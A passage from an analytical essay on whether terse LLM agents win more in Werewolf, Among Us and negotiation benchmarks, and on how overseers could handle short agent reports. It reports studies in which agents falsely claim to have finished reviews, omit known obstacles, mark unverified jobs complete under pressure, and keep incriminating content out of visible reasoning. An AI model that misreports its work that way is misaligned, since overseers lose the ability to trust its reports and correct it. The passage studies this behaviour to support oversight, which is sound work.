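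Such a drop doesn't mean that brevity itself hurts. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that cutting off a small Qwen model's answers at 2,048 tokens lowered its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%. The model hit the limit in 93.3% of its attempts, often before reaching a conclusion. Versions trained to be concise used about the same number of tokens and stayed within 1.4 points of the original score.

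In these tests, the limit mostly cut reasoning short. A limit on public messages in a game would cut off the end of a speech, where a player may name a suspect or answer an accusation. A single limit on private reasoning and public speech could do more damage, because a model might use up its allowance before it says anything. It would then seem terse and lose because it ran out of space, not because it chose to say little.

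Researchers can check for this by reporting the truncation rate, the share of outputs that stop because they reach the limit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends raising the limit and testing again whenever a low score comes with a high truncation rate. In one of its examples, doubling the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens lowered truncation from 3.0% to 0.2% and raised accuracy from 92.04% to 93.18%. The same check would suit the Werewolf platform with the 240-character limit.

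Raising the output limit doesn't always show whether truncation caused a drop in accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy fell when outputs became very long, and that the pattern remained after the limit rose from about 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The researchers concluded that truncation was not the cause. But most answers that overran the first limit also overran the second, so the test still cut them off. Some of those answers might not have finished under any limit.

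### Wins that come from another skill

An impostor in Among Us can win by talking its way out of suspicion or by killing efficiently and staying alive until time runs out. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) presents AmongUs-X, a benchmark built to distinguish these two ways of winning. It covers 8,718 games with 21 models from seven families.

At the start of each meeting, before anyone speaks, every player privately states how likely each of the others is to be an impostor. The players do this again after the discussion, just before they vote. An impostor's deceptive efficacy is the average drop in the crew's suspicion of it:

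deceptive efficacy = average of (suspicion before − suspicion after)

Suppose three crewmates put the chance that Red is an impostor at 20%, 30% and 40% before a meeting, and at 10%, 20% and 30% after it. Red's deceptive efficacy is 0.10. If their suspicion had risen by the same amount, it would be −0.10. A crewmate's detection skill is 1 minus the average squared error of their estimates, so a crewmate who is certain and right about everyone scores 1.

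Twenty of the models then played one another in 6,798 games. Mirakhor rated each model separately as crew and as impostor, using only wins and losses, and tried three ways of calculating the ratings. The table shows how strongly the ratings correlated with each skill. The last column uses a score that combines an impostor's kills with how long it survived.

| Rating method | Crew rating and detection skill | Impostor rating and deceptive efficacy | Impostor rating and kills with survival |
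|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| TrueSkill | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

With the win-rate method, detection skill accounts for about 66% of the variance in crew ratings, but deceptive efficacy accounts for only about 5% of the variance in impostor ratings. The contrast is smaller with the other two methods, mainly because crew ratings follow detection less closely. With only twenty models, the correlation of 0.22 between deceptive efficacy and impostor ratings has an approximate 95% interval of −0.25 to 0.60, so impostor ratings might follow deception moderately well. Still, the results show that a high impostor rating is poor evidence of skill at deceiving.

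Mirakhor also had each model play against copies of itself. Average deceptive efficacy was negative for every model, from −0.167 to −0.005, so crews usually left meetings more suspicious of the impostor than before. Impostors still won about 26% of the games. Four crewmates won 93.5% of games against one impostor but only 45.6% against two.

Mirakhor concludes that the impostors won without deceiving anyone, but the measure may miss some deception. When a witness reports the killing, suspicion will rise even if the impostor persuades half the group to doubt the witness. The simulator also checks claims about location against its logs and can put "LIE DETECTED" in a listener's prompt, which makes a false alibi unusually hard to maintain. A fairer test would compare the same meeting with and without the impostor's words.

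These results make any correlation between length and winning hard to interpret, including the −0.07 that Idziejczak and colleagues found in their Among Us tournament. A terse model may win because it identifies impostors well or kills at the right moment, even if its messages deceive nobody. When models played copies of themselves, those better at detection tended to score worse on kills and survival as impostors (*r* = −0.62). A trait associated with good detection could therefore appear helpful in one role and harmful in the other, and combining the roles could hide both effects.

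AmongUs-X would be poorly suited to studying natural differences in length, because players may use only two to four sentences in their first statement of each meeting. The benchmark also affects what the models say. A program rejects messages that break certain rules, such as those in which an impostor admits where the killing happened, and it raised the share of impostor messages that contained a deceptive alibi from 17.8% to 54.6%.

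Negotiation tests have a similar problem when they count deals. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. When a deal was possible, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached one 99.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did 99.3% of the time. In those deals, however, Claude kept about 70% of the available value and Doubao kept 52%. Comparing the deal rates of two such models would show almost nothing about whether terse negotiators do better.

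### What else changes the length of a message

Even with a good measure of skill, raw length is a poor measure of an agent's strategy. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of agents that exchanged messages before each move in two simple games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The experiments varied the language, whether each agent was told to be cooperative or selfish, and whether the agents knew the number of rounds. The table gives average message lengths, in characters, for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

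| Condition | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic, number of rounds unknown | 562 | 418 |
| Arabic, number of rounds known | 597 | 380 |
| English, number of rounds unknown | 651 | 521 |
| English, number of rounds known | 683 | 496 |
| Vietnamese, number of rounds unknown | 723 | 582 |
| Vietnamese, number of rounds known | 704 | 541 |
| Two cooperative agents | 670 | 454 |
| Two selfish agents | 627 | 503 |

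Llama wrote more than GPT-4o whenever the conditions matched, but GPT-4o wrote more in Vietnamese than Llama did in Arabic when neither was told the number of rounds. Some of the difference between languages comes from their writing systems. Buscemi and colleagues note that written Arabic may be shorter because it usually omits the marks for short vowels.

GPT-4o wrote shorter messages in all three languages when it knew the number of rounds. Llama wrote longer ones in Arabic and English but slightly shorter ones in Vietnamese. The researchers suggest that Llama plans ahead and puts more effort into cooperation, while GPT-4o concentrates on carrying out its strategy. Message length alone can't confirm either explanation.

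Personality could produce a false correlation between length and success. Pairs that included a selfish agent tended to do worse, particularly in English and Vietnamese when the agents could talk. Two selfish Llama agents wrote less than two cooperative ones, while two selfish GPT-4o agents wrote more. In a study that mixed these personalities, terse Llama agents could do worse and terse GPT-4o agents better, even if length had no effect.

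Message length also varies with the length of the game. In English, when the agents didn't know the number of rounds, Llama averaged 341 characters in one-round games and 651 in ten-round games. Messages grew sharply between the first and second rounds, then levelled off from about the third. Comparisons of message length should therefore use the same language, instructions, role and round of the game.

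### Separating wording from moves

TERMS-Bench separates an opponent's words from its moves. A program plays the other side of each negotiation and decides whether to accept an offer or what price to propose. GPT-5.2 then puts that decision into words but can't change the price. All 13 models faced the same 1,800 simulated negotiations, so differences in their results don't come from some models drawing easier opponents.

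In some negotiations, the opponent's wording gave informative clues about how hard it would bargain, while in others the clues were weak. All 13 models kept less of the available value when the clues were informative, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically clear for nine of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly wording led the models to concede too much. A grader who rewarded agents for giving or using more information might therefore favour worse negotiators.

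The same benchmark could test the effect of an opponent's message length by having GPT-5.2 express the same offer in ten words or in a hundred. It couldn't easily test the effect of the length of a model's own messages, because the program bases its decision to accept on the offer, its own urgency, the time left and how the model has conceded, so a persuasive message has no effect on it.

Other studies check afterwards whether length could explain their results. In *MemeEconomy* by Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), LLM agents choose memes to post for upvotes. When the researchers threatened to eliminate agents that missed a target, GPT-5.1 chose harmful memes more often but mentioned the harm in only 43% of those cases, down from 100%. The researchers also compared the length of explanations, since shorter ones would leave less room to mention harm. Across five models, explanations averaged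 749 characters without the threat and 763 with it (p = 0.295).

Length is therefore unlikely to account for the result, especially since the small difference is the opposite of what we would expect if it did. But the averages cover every round, so explanations for harmful choices might still have become shorter while the others became longer. Although comparing average lengths is a suitable check when a study is about something else, researchers have to vary length to learn whether it matters.

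*Beyond Survival* (2025) shows that rewording other players' messages can change a model's test scores. The researchers rewrote Werewolf speeches in objective language to see whether persuasive wording was misleading the models. DeepSeek-R1's decision score rose by 6.9%, but its speech score fell by 5.5%. GPT-5-nano's decision score fell by 4.1%. Some of these changes may be random, or the rewriting may have removed useful content.

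The Werewolf experiment by Li and colleagues controls for both problems more carefully. They replayed each day of 30 seven-player games, rewriting one living player's messages at a time, for a total of 4,335 replays, including those with no rewriting. Players rated one another's reliability from 1 to 10. These ratings changed by 0.62 points on average even when the wording stayed the same, and rewriting the messages added at most about 0.01 points.

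The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but a tiny effect of vocabulary on trust in these games. But all the players were copies of one DeepSeek model, and each replay lasted only a day, so a small effect could still build up over a whole game or appear with other models.

Li and colleagues also used a neutral paraphrase, which reworded a message without making its vocabulary simpler or more elaborate. Comparing the other versions with this one separates the effect of vocabulary from the effect of rewording. Simple and elaborate wording each changed votes about four percentage points more often than the neutral paraphrase did, but these differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

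Some styles could not be tested without changing the message. One indirect rewrite turned an accusation that a player was protecting a fellow wolf into "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means." Both human raters thought only 8% of the indirect rewrites kept the original meaning, so the researchers left that style out of the replays.

### The missing experiment

A test of concision could use the same replay method but vary the length of a message. Suppose Red has just explained where it was before someone found the body. The researchers would save the game at that point and continue it with each of these versions of Red's explanation.

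| Version of Red's answer | Content | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, replayed several times | Complete | Random variation between replays |
| Paraphrase of about the same length | Complete | The effect of rewriting |
| Short version, about 15 words | Complete | The effect of concision |
| Long version, about 80 words | Complete | The effect of padding |
| Incomplete version, about 8 words | Omits the walk past the body | The effect of omission |

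If the incomplete version helped Red but the complete short version did not, Red would have gained from hiding a fact rather than from being concise.

The long version must not add new reasons, but even padding can change the impression Red makes. Red's original eighty words include sympathy for the group and a hope that the answer helps, which might make Red seem friendly or nervous. The researchers could use several kinds of padding, such as repetition and slower phrasing, to see whether any effect comes from length in general.

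People who don't know the experiment's purpose should list the claims, reasons and requests in each version, along with how certain Red sounds. If the lists differ between versions that are meant to be complete, the researchers should discard the whole set. Li and colleagues used the original message when a rewrite failed twice, which made the altered games more like the controls. Short rewrites would probably fail more often than long ones, so doing the same here would especially weaken the test of concision.

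The versions should also perform the same kind of speech act, such as an explanation or an accusation. Milkowski and Weninger found that Among Us agents mostly used directive language, while impostors gave slightly more explanations and denials. An explanation usually needs more words than an instruction, so comparing the two would mix the effect of a message's purpose with the effect of its length.

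After Red's answer, the other players should be free to respond, because a concise answer may prompt a question that a long one would have obscured. No length limit should cut off either version. The researchers would record suspicion of Red before and after the message, the votes against Red and the final winner. They would need to repeat the experiment with honest and dishonest speakers, and with several models as listeners.

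Recording suspicion matters because a change in wins can be hard to explain. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Werewolf agents a program's running estimates of everyone's role. The villagers' side won 39% of games with the estimates and 20.5% without them. But the agents' actions matched the estimates only about 21% of the time, and the estimates helped the villagers' side more when only the wolves received them than when only the villagers' side did. Gao and colleagues therefore leave open why the villagers' side won more often.

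The replay experiment would show whether shortening a message helps its speaker, but not whether naturally terse agents are more competent. Testing the latter would require many models that choose their own message lengths under the same conditions, and a separate measure of each skill, as in AmongUs-X.

### How many games it would take

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. To detect a correlation *r* with 80% power, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, a researcher needs about this many independent observations:

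n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the required power. For a correlation of 0.07, z is 0.0701, and the formula gives about 1,600 observations. The sign of the correlation does not change this number.

| Size of correlation | Independent observations needed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 29 |
| 0.30 | 85 |
| 0.20 | 194 |
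| 0.10 | 783 |
| 0.07 | 1,600 |

With 640 independent observations, a study would detect a true correlation of 0.07 only about 42% of the time. A comparison of 20 models, with one average length and one rating for each, could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.59 or more.

Messages from the same game are not independent, because they share players, roles and events. If each game supplies ten observations and the correlation between any two of them is 0.1, the required number of observations rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 3,040, or 304 games. To account for this dependence, Li and colleagues treated their 30 games, not their 4,335 replays, as the independent units.

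In an experiment with equal numbers of short and long messages, a correlation of 0.07 would mean that one version won about 53.5% of its games and the other 46.5%. If each version were tested in separate games, the researchers would need about 800 games per version. Replaying the same saved game with both versions could reduce that number, because many pairs would end with the same winner. If only 20% of pairs ended with different winners, about 320 pairs would be enough.

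Pairing helps only if the two games stay similar. Gao and colleagues gave both games in each pair the same random seed, which fixed some of the chance events. Their test statistic implies that about 80 of the 200 pairs had different winners, close to the 87 expected if the games had been unrelated. Replaying a game from a save made just before Red's answer would keep more of its history the same than reusing a seed does. Measuring votes and suspicion would probably take fewer replays than measuring wins, because the winner also depends on every later kill and vote.

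## Whether overseers should treat terse agents differently

Nobody has yet run the replay experiment that would show whether concise speakers do better, but people who deploy agents still have to decide how to treat one that says little. An overseer is a person or system responsible for noticing and correcting an agent's bad behaviour. A terse agent is one that habitually writes shorter messages than others in the same role and task. An overseer could review more of a terse agent's work, let it do less on its own, or ask it for longer answers.

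Suppose a company asks an agent to buy 200 office chairs with a warranty. The agent writes to the supplier, "We can pay $85 each." The supplier accepts the price but refuses to include a warranty. The agent buys the chairs anyway and reports to the manager, "Bought 200 chairs at $85." Both messages are short, but only the second harms the company, because it omits that the chairs have no warranty.

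### Messages, reports and written reasoning

The manager wants the agent to keep some things from the supplier, such as the most the company would pay. A rule that pushed the agent to write more to suppliers could cost the company money. The overseer may also want to stop the agent from lying to suppliers, but length is little help with that, because a lie can be as short as "This is our final offer."

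The report is different because the agent is supposed to work for the manager who reads it. The manager can reasonably expect the agent to follow Grice's maxim of quantity and mention a refused warranty. An agent that leaves it out exploits that expectation.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers may be able to read some of it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. Only 670 contained any visible reasoning, and the median passage was 40 characters long. The researchers think these passages were summaries, so their length may reflect the software more than the agent. Longer reasoning isn't necessarily reassuring either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information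 in its reasoning.

The case for treating terse agents differently is therefore strongest for their reports.

### What short reports can leave out

A short report gives the overseer fewer claims to check. The manager can confirm "Bought 200 chairs at $85" against the invoice, but nothing in it would prompt the manager to look for the warranty. If the agent had falsely added "warranty included", the manager could at least have discovered the lie by reading the contract.

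Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' final reports with logs of what the agents had done. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Many of the missing actions were probably trivial, and few developers would want to hear about every file an agent opened. But a developer who reads only the report relies on the agent to judge which actions are worth reporting. In interviews the researchers cite, developers said they relied on summaries and spot checks instead of reviewing everything.

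Current agents sometimes leave out things that clearly matter. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card calls these "known obstacles", so the models were aware of them. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

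The new models also use fewer output tokens on demanding tasks, but those tokens can include reasoning and code, so their reports may not have become shorter.

When an agent leaves a failure out of its answer, a user might appreciate the directness and mistake the omission for good editing. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents tasks with broken tools or missing files. Instead of honestly reporting that it couldn't open a file, a deceptive agent would answer from another source without mentioning the failure.

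Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents mislead users about unfinished work when nothing prevents them from finishing it. They gave twelve models file-review tasks, such as deciding whether a payments service was ready to release. All the files fit within each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it, yet agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). They also planted defects in the files to see whether the agents would report them.

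| What the agent reported | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |

Agents that read something from every file missed 32.4% of the defects. The prompts asked the agents to report how they scoped their reviews, so those that didn't mention the gap had a clear reason to mention it. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably.

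### How well other agents notice omissions

If agents could reliably detect one another's omissions, an overseer could use one agent to check another. *WOLF*, the Werewolf benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, gives some evidence on whether they can. After each public statement, the speaker privately labels it as truthful or as one of four kinds of deception. Omission withholds information that would change how listeners interpret the statement. Distortion exaggerates, minimises or reframes true facts, misdirection draws attention to something less relevant, and fabrication invents facts. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) also separates omission from fabrication, and cites *WOLF* as an example of agents withholding information about their roles to avoid detection.

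The other players judge whether each statement is deceptive. The table shows the average share of them who thought it was.

| Speaker's own label | Statements | Observers who called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 426 | 51.4% |
| Omission | 129 | 57.5% |
| Misdirection | 51 | 45.5% |
| Fabrication | 28 | 40.1% |
| Distortion | 76 | 35.5% |

Agarwal and colleagues write that observers often miss omissions and catch fabrications more reliably, but in these figures observers called omissions deceptive more often than any other kind of statement.

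The observers were still poor at telling omissions from the truth, because they also distrusted more than half of the truthful statements. Of the 555 statements labelled as truthful or as omissions, 23% were omissions. If an observer called one of these statements deceptive, the chance that it was an omission would rise only to about 25%.

Even this small difference is uncertain. The speakers labelled their own statements and may have misjudged them, and some of the paper's figures conflict. For example, the abstract reports that wolves deceived in 31% of their turns, but in the breakdown by role they labelled 56 of 74 statements (76%) as deceptive. The paper also doesn't relate the observers' judgments to message length, so it can't show whether short statements attracted more suspicion.

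Withholding information can also be good play, as it often is for the Seer. Observers called 61.8% of the Seer's statements deceptive, slightly more than the wolves' 60.1%. Their average suspicion of the Seer was 57.2% before it revealed its information and 48.5% afterwards. An overseer who penalised every omission in messages to other players would often penalise the Seer for playing well.

### Why length is a poor reason for suspicion

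Omissions in reports are a problem, but an overseer can't find them just by looking for short reports. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, reports covered a similar share of the actions whether or not a human later had to correct the work, so picking out the reports that covered the least would have been a poor way to find the sessions that needed correction. However, developers can't correct problems they never notice, so some of the uncorrected sessions may have had serious omissions too.

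Agents can mislead people by making false claims as well as by leaving information out. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, Grok-4.6 did not mention the gap in its coverage in 65.9% of its incomplete reviews, and falsely claimed a complete review in only 9.8%. Claude Opus 5 always mentioned its coverage in some way, but falsely claimed a complete review in 59.0% of its incomplete ones. An overseer who looked only for missing information would catch many of Grok's misleading reports and none of Claude's.

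The honest report is sometimes the short one. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested nine models on tasks that were impossible because a critical tool was missing. Even the best model wrongly carried on in 23.5% of them, and carrying on often took two to five times as many tokens as stopping early. An agent that writes "I can't finish because the download tool is missing" has told the user what they need to know. If overseers flagged agents for brevity, they could flag that one and miss another that wrote several pages about a task it couldn't do.

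The length of an agent's responses also depends on things unrelated to its honesty, such as its language and its prompt. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints about worse responses to three changes, one of them a system prompt change meant to reduce verbosity. An overseer who saw shorter responses after such a change would learn something about the prompt, but very little about whether the agent was hiding anything. The complaints suggest that developers should check what else changes when they ask for brevity.

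Asking for longer reports might make important facts harder to find. The chair-buying agent could disclose the refused warranty in the ninth paragraph of a 900-word report, after a long account of how it compared suppliers, and the manager might still miss it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which people found agents' full action records cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors increased their confidence more than their accuracy.

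If terse reports drew extra review, agents could also learn to pad them, much as chatbots learn to pad answers when a reward model favours length. A developer who then penalised length might overcorrect, as the makers of some recent reward models did. Neither the extra review nor the length penalty would give the agent a reason to mention the warranty.

### A brevity flag on 10,000 conversations

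Even if harmful agents tend to be terse, most terse agents may be harmless. In an invented example, an overseer is responsible for 10,000 agent conversations, 100 of which are harmful. A program flags conversations in which the agent wrote unusually little. It flags 40% of the harmful conversations and 20% of the harmless ones, so brevity is a better clue here than much of the evidence suggests.

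| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as brief | 40 | 1,980 | 2,020 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 7,920 | 7,980 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

About 98% of the flags are false. If a person needs ten minutes to review each flagged conversation, the reviews will take about 337 hours, including 330 hours on harmless conversations. The program also misses most of the harmful ones.

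Flagging terse agents would help reviewers somewhat, because about 2% of flagged conversations would be harmful, compared with about 1% of conversations chosen at random. But a 2% chance of harm would hardly justify restricting a terse agent or accusing it of hiding something.

Even a much better flag would mostly mark harmless conversations. If it caught 90% of 100 harmful conversations and wrongly marked only 5% of 9,900 harmless ones, it would mark 90 harmful and 495 harmless conversations, so about 85% of the flags would be false.

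Brevity might still help an overseer choose which conversations to give a more resource-intensive check. Suppose a second program compares each agent's report with a log of its actions, and that it catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, regardless of length.

| Conversations checked | Harmful ones caught | Harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 2,020 brief ones | 32 | 99 |
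| All 10,000 | 80 | 495 |

Checking only the brief conversations avoids 396 false alarms but misses 48 harmful conversations that the second program would have caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of running the program and reviewing its flags. OpenAI monitors all tool-using work in its external deployment of GPT-6 Astra and says this has a "significant compute cost". An overseer who can't afford to monitor everything has to choose what to check, and possible damage is probably a better guide than length. An agent that can spend money or delete files deserves more attention than one that can only suggest wording for an email, however briefly either writes.

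### Four policies

An overseer doesn't have to choose between flagging terse agents and ignoring omissions. The table compares four policies for reports.

| Policy | What it could catch | What it could miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | Whatever the ordinary checks find | Omissions that those checks don't cover | Nothing extra |
| Comparison with the agent's own usual length | A sudden change in how much it reports | An agent that always leaves out the same thing | Past reports on similar tasks, and false alarms when the task or prompt changes |
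| Required disclosures, whatever the length | Missing answers about known risks | False answers, unless someone checks them, and risks that nobody listed | Designing the questions and checking the answers |
| Follow-up questions | Gaps that the overseer notices | Gaps that nobody thinks to ask about | The overseer's time, and delays to the agent's work |

An overseer can supervise terse agents without treating them differently from other agents. If it already compares every report with the action log, a separate rule for short reports may add little. If it only reads the reports, it probably won't notice omissions like the missing warranty.

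Comparing an agent with itself is fairer than comparing it with other agents, because it allows for differences between models and languages. If the chair-buying agent usually writes about 120 words after a purchase and today writes five, the manager has a reason to ask what happened. The reason may be harmless, since a routine purchase needs less explanation than a difficult one. But if the agent has never mentioned a refused warranty, a report that omits one will look normal. A prompt change like Anthropic's could also make every report look unusually short on the same day.

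The company could address the omission directly by making the agent state after each purchase which of the manager's requirements it failed to meet, what stopped it, and what it didn't verify. "Warranty refused" would be enough. If the agent left the answer blank, the manager could treat the blank as bad news, as Grossman's buyers do with an unlabelled box. To hide the refusal, the agent would have to make a false statement, which the manager could check against the contract.

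The evidence that agents obey such requirements is mixed. Codex omitted substantially fewer obstacles with OpenAI's added instructions, but most agents in the study by Smyth and colleagues misled the user despite instructions to report how they had scoped their reviews. In that study, rejecting every report that didn't mention its coverage would have stopped the 213 misleading reports that left out the gap in coverage, but not the 409 that falsely claimed a complete review.

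Pressure to succeed can also lead agents to violate a requirement. In one case from *DecepEval* (2026), an agent revoking login credentials needed independent verification before it could mark the job complete, but its instructions also urged it to proceed and report success. The agent recognised the conflict and reported the job as complete anyway. Agents deceived more often under this kind of pressure in all three of the benchmark's tasks, so an overseer who asks for honest disclosures shouldn't also press agents to report success.

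Somebody therefore has to check the answers. *AgentDecept* (2026) compares agents' reports with time-ordered evidence from the tools they used and separates misleading reports from honestly reported failures. Smyth and colleagues used a program to determine which files an agent had read, then had an LLM judge whether the agent's report disclosed that it hadn't read the others. Asking agents to list the files they didn't open would make this comparison easier, because an ordinary program could check the list.

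LLMs can be unreliable at judging whether evidence supports a claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hand-coded 99 claims that a model had already judged and found 63 unsupported. The model had accepted 37 of those 63. They drew no conclusions about false claims from the model's verdicts, and an overseer should be equally careful about using such a model to clear agents of lying. Disclosures are easier to check if they name specific files, commands or amounts.

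A manager can fill gaps in the required list by asking follow-up questions. Asking "Did the supplier agree to the warranty?" takes a few seconds, and the agent can answer in one word. Asking a second time worked on Richard Ofshe in court.

It is less clear how much questions help when the overseer doesn't know what is missing. In *WOLF*, average suspicion of wolves rose from about 52% in early rounds to 62% by the end, while suspicion of ordinary villagers stayed at about 44 to 46%. This could mean that longer conversations expose liars, but players also have more votes and deaths to reason from in later rounds. Questioning the debaters didn't make Khan and colleagues' human judges more accurate, but an overseer may need questions more when no opponent is there to point out what an agent left out.

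Word count is a poor way to decide which agents to ask about the warranty. If the manager questions only agents with short reports, an agent that writes 900 words without mentioning the warranty won't be asked. The manager should ask whenever a report doesn't mention the warranty, and needn't ask an agent whose whole report is "Bought 200 chairs at $85, warranty refused."

An overseer who wants honest disclosures must also avoid punishing agents for making them. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, agents that admitted an incomplete review missed more defects than agents that hid it, partly because many admissions came from reviews of mathematical proofs, where defects were especially hard to find. But an overseer who scored agents only on the defects they found would have given the honest ones the worst scores.

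Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may cause some of the false claims, if graders score agents lower for admitting to partial work than for claiming to have finished. After an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI tried to counter this by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Rewarding honesty about impossible tasks may not be enough to make agents honest about possible tasks they didn't finish.
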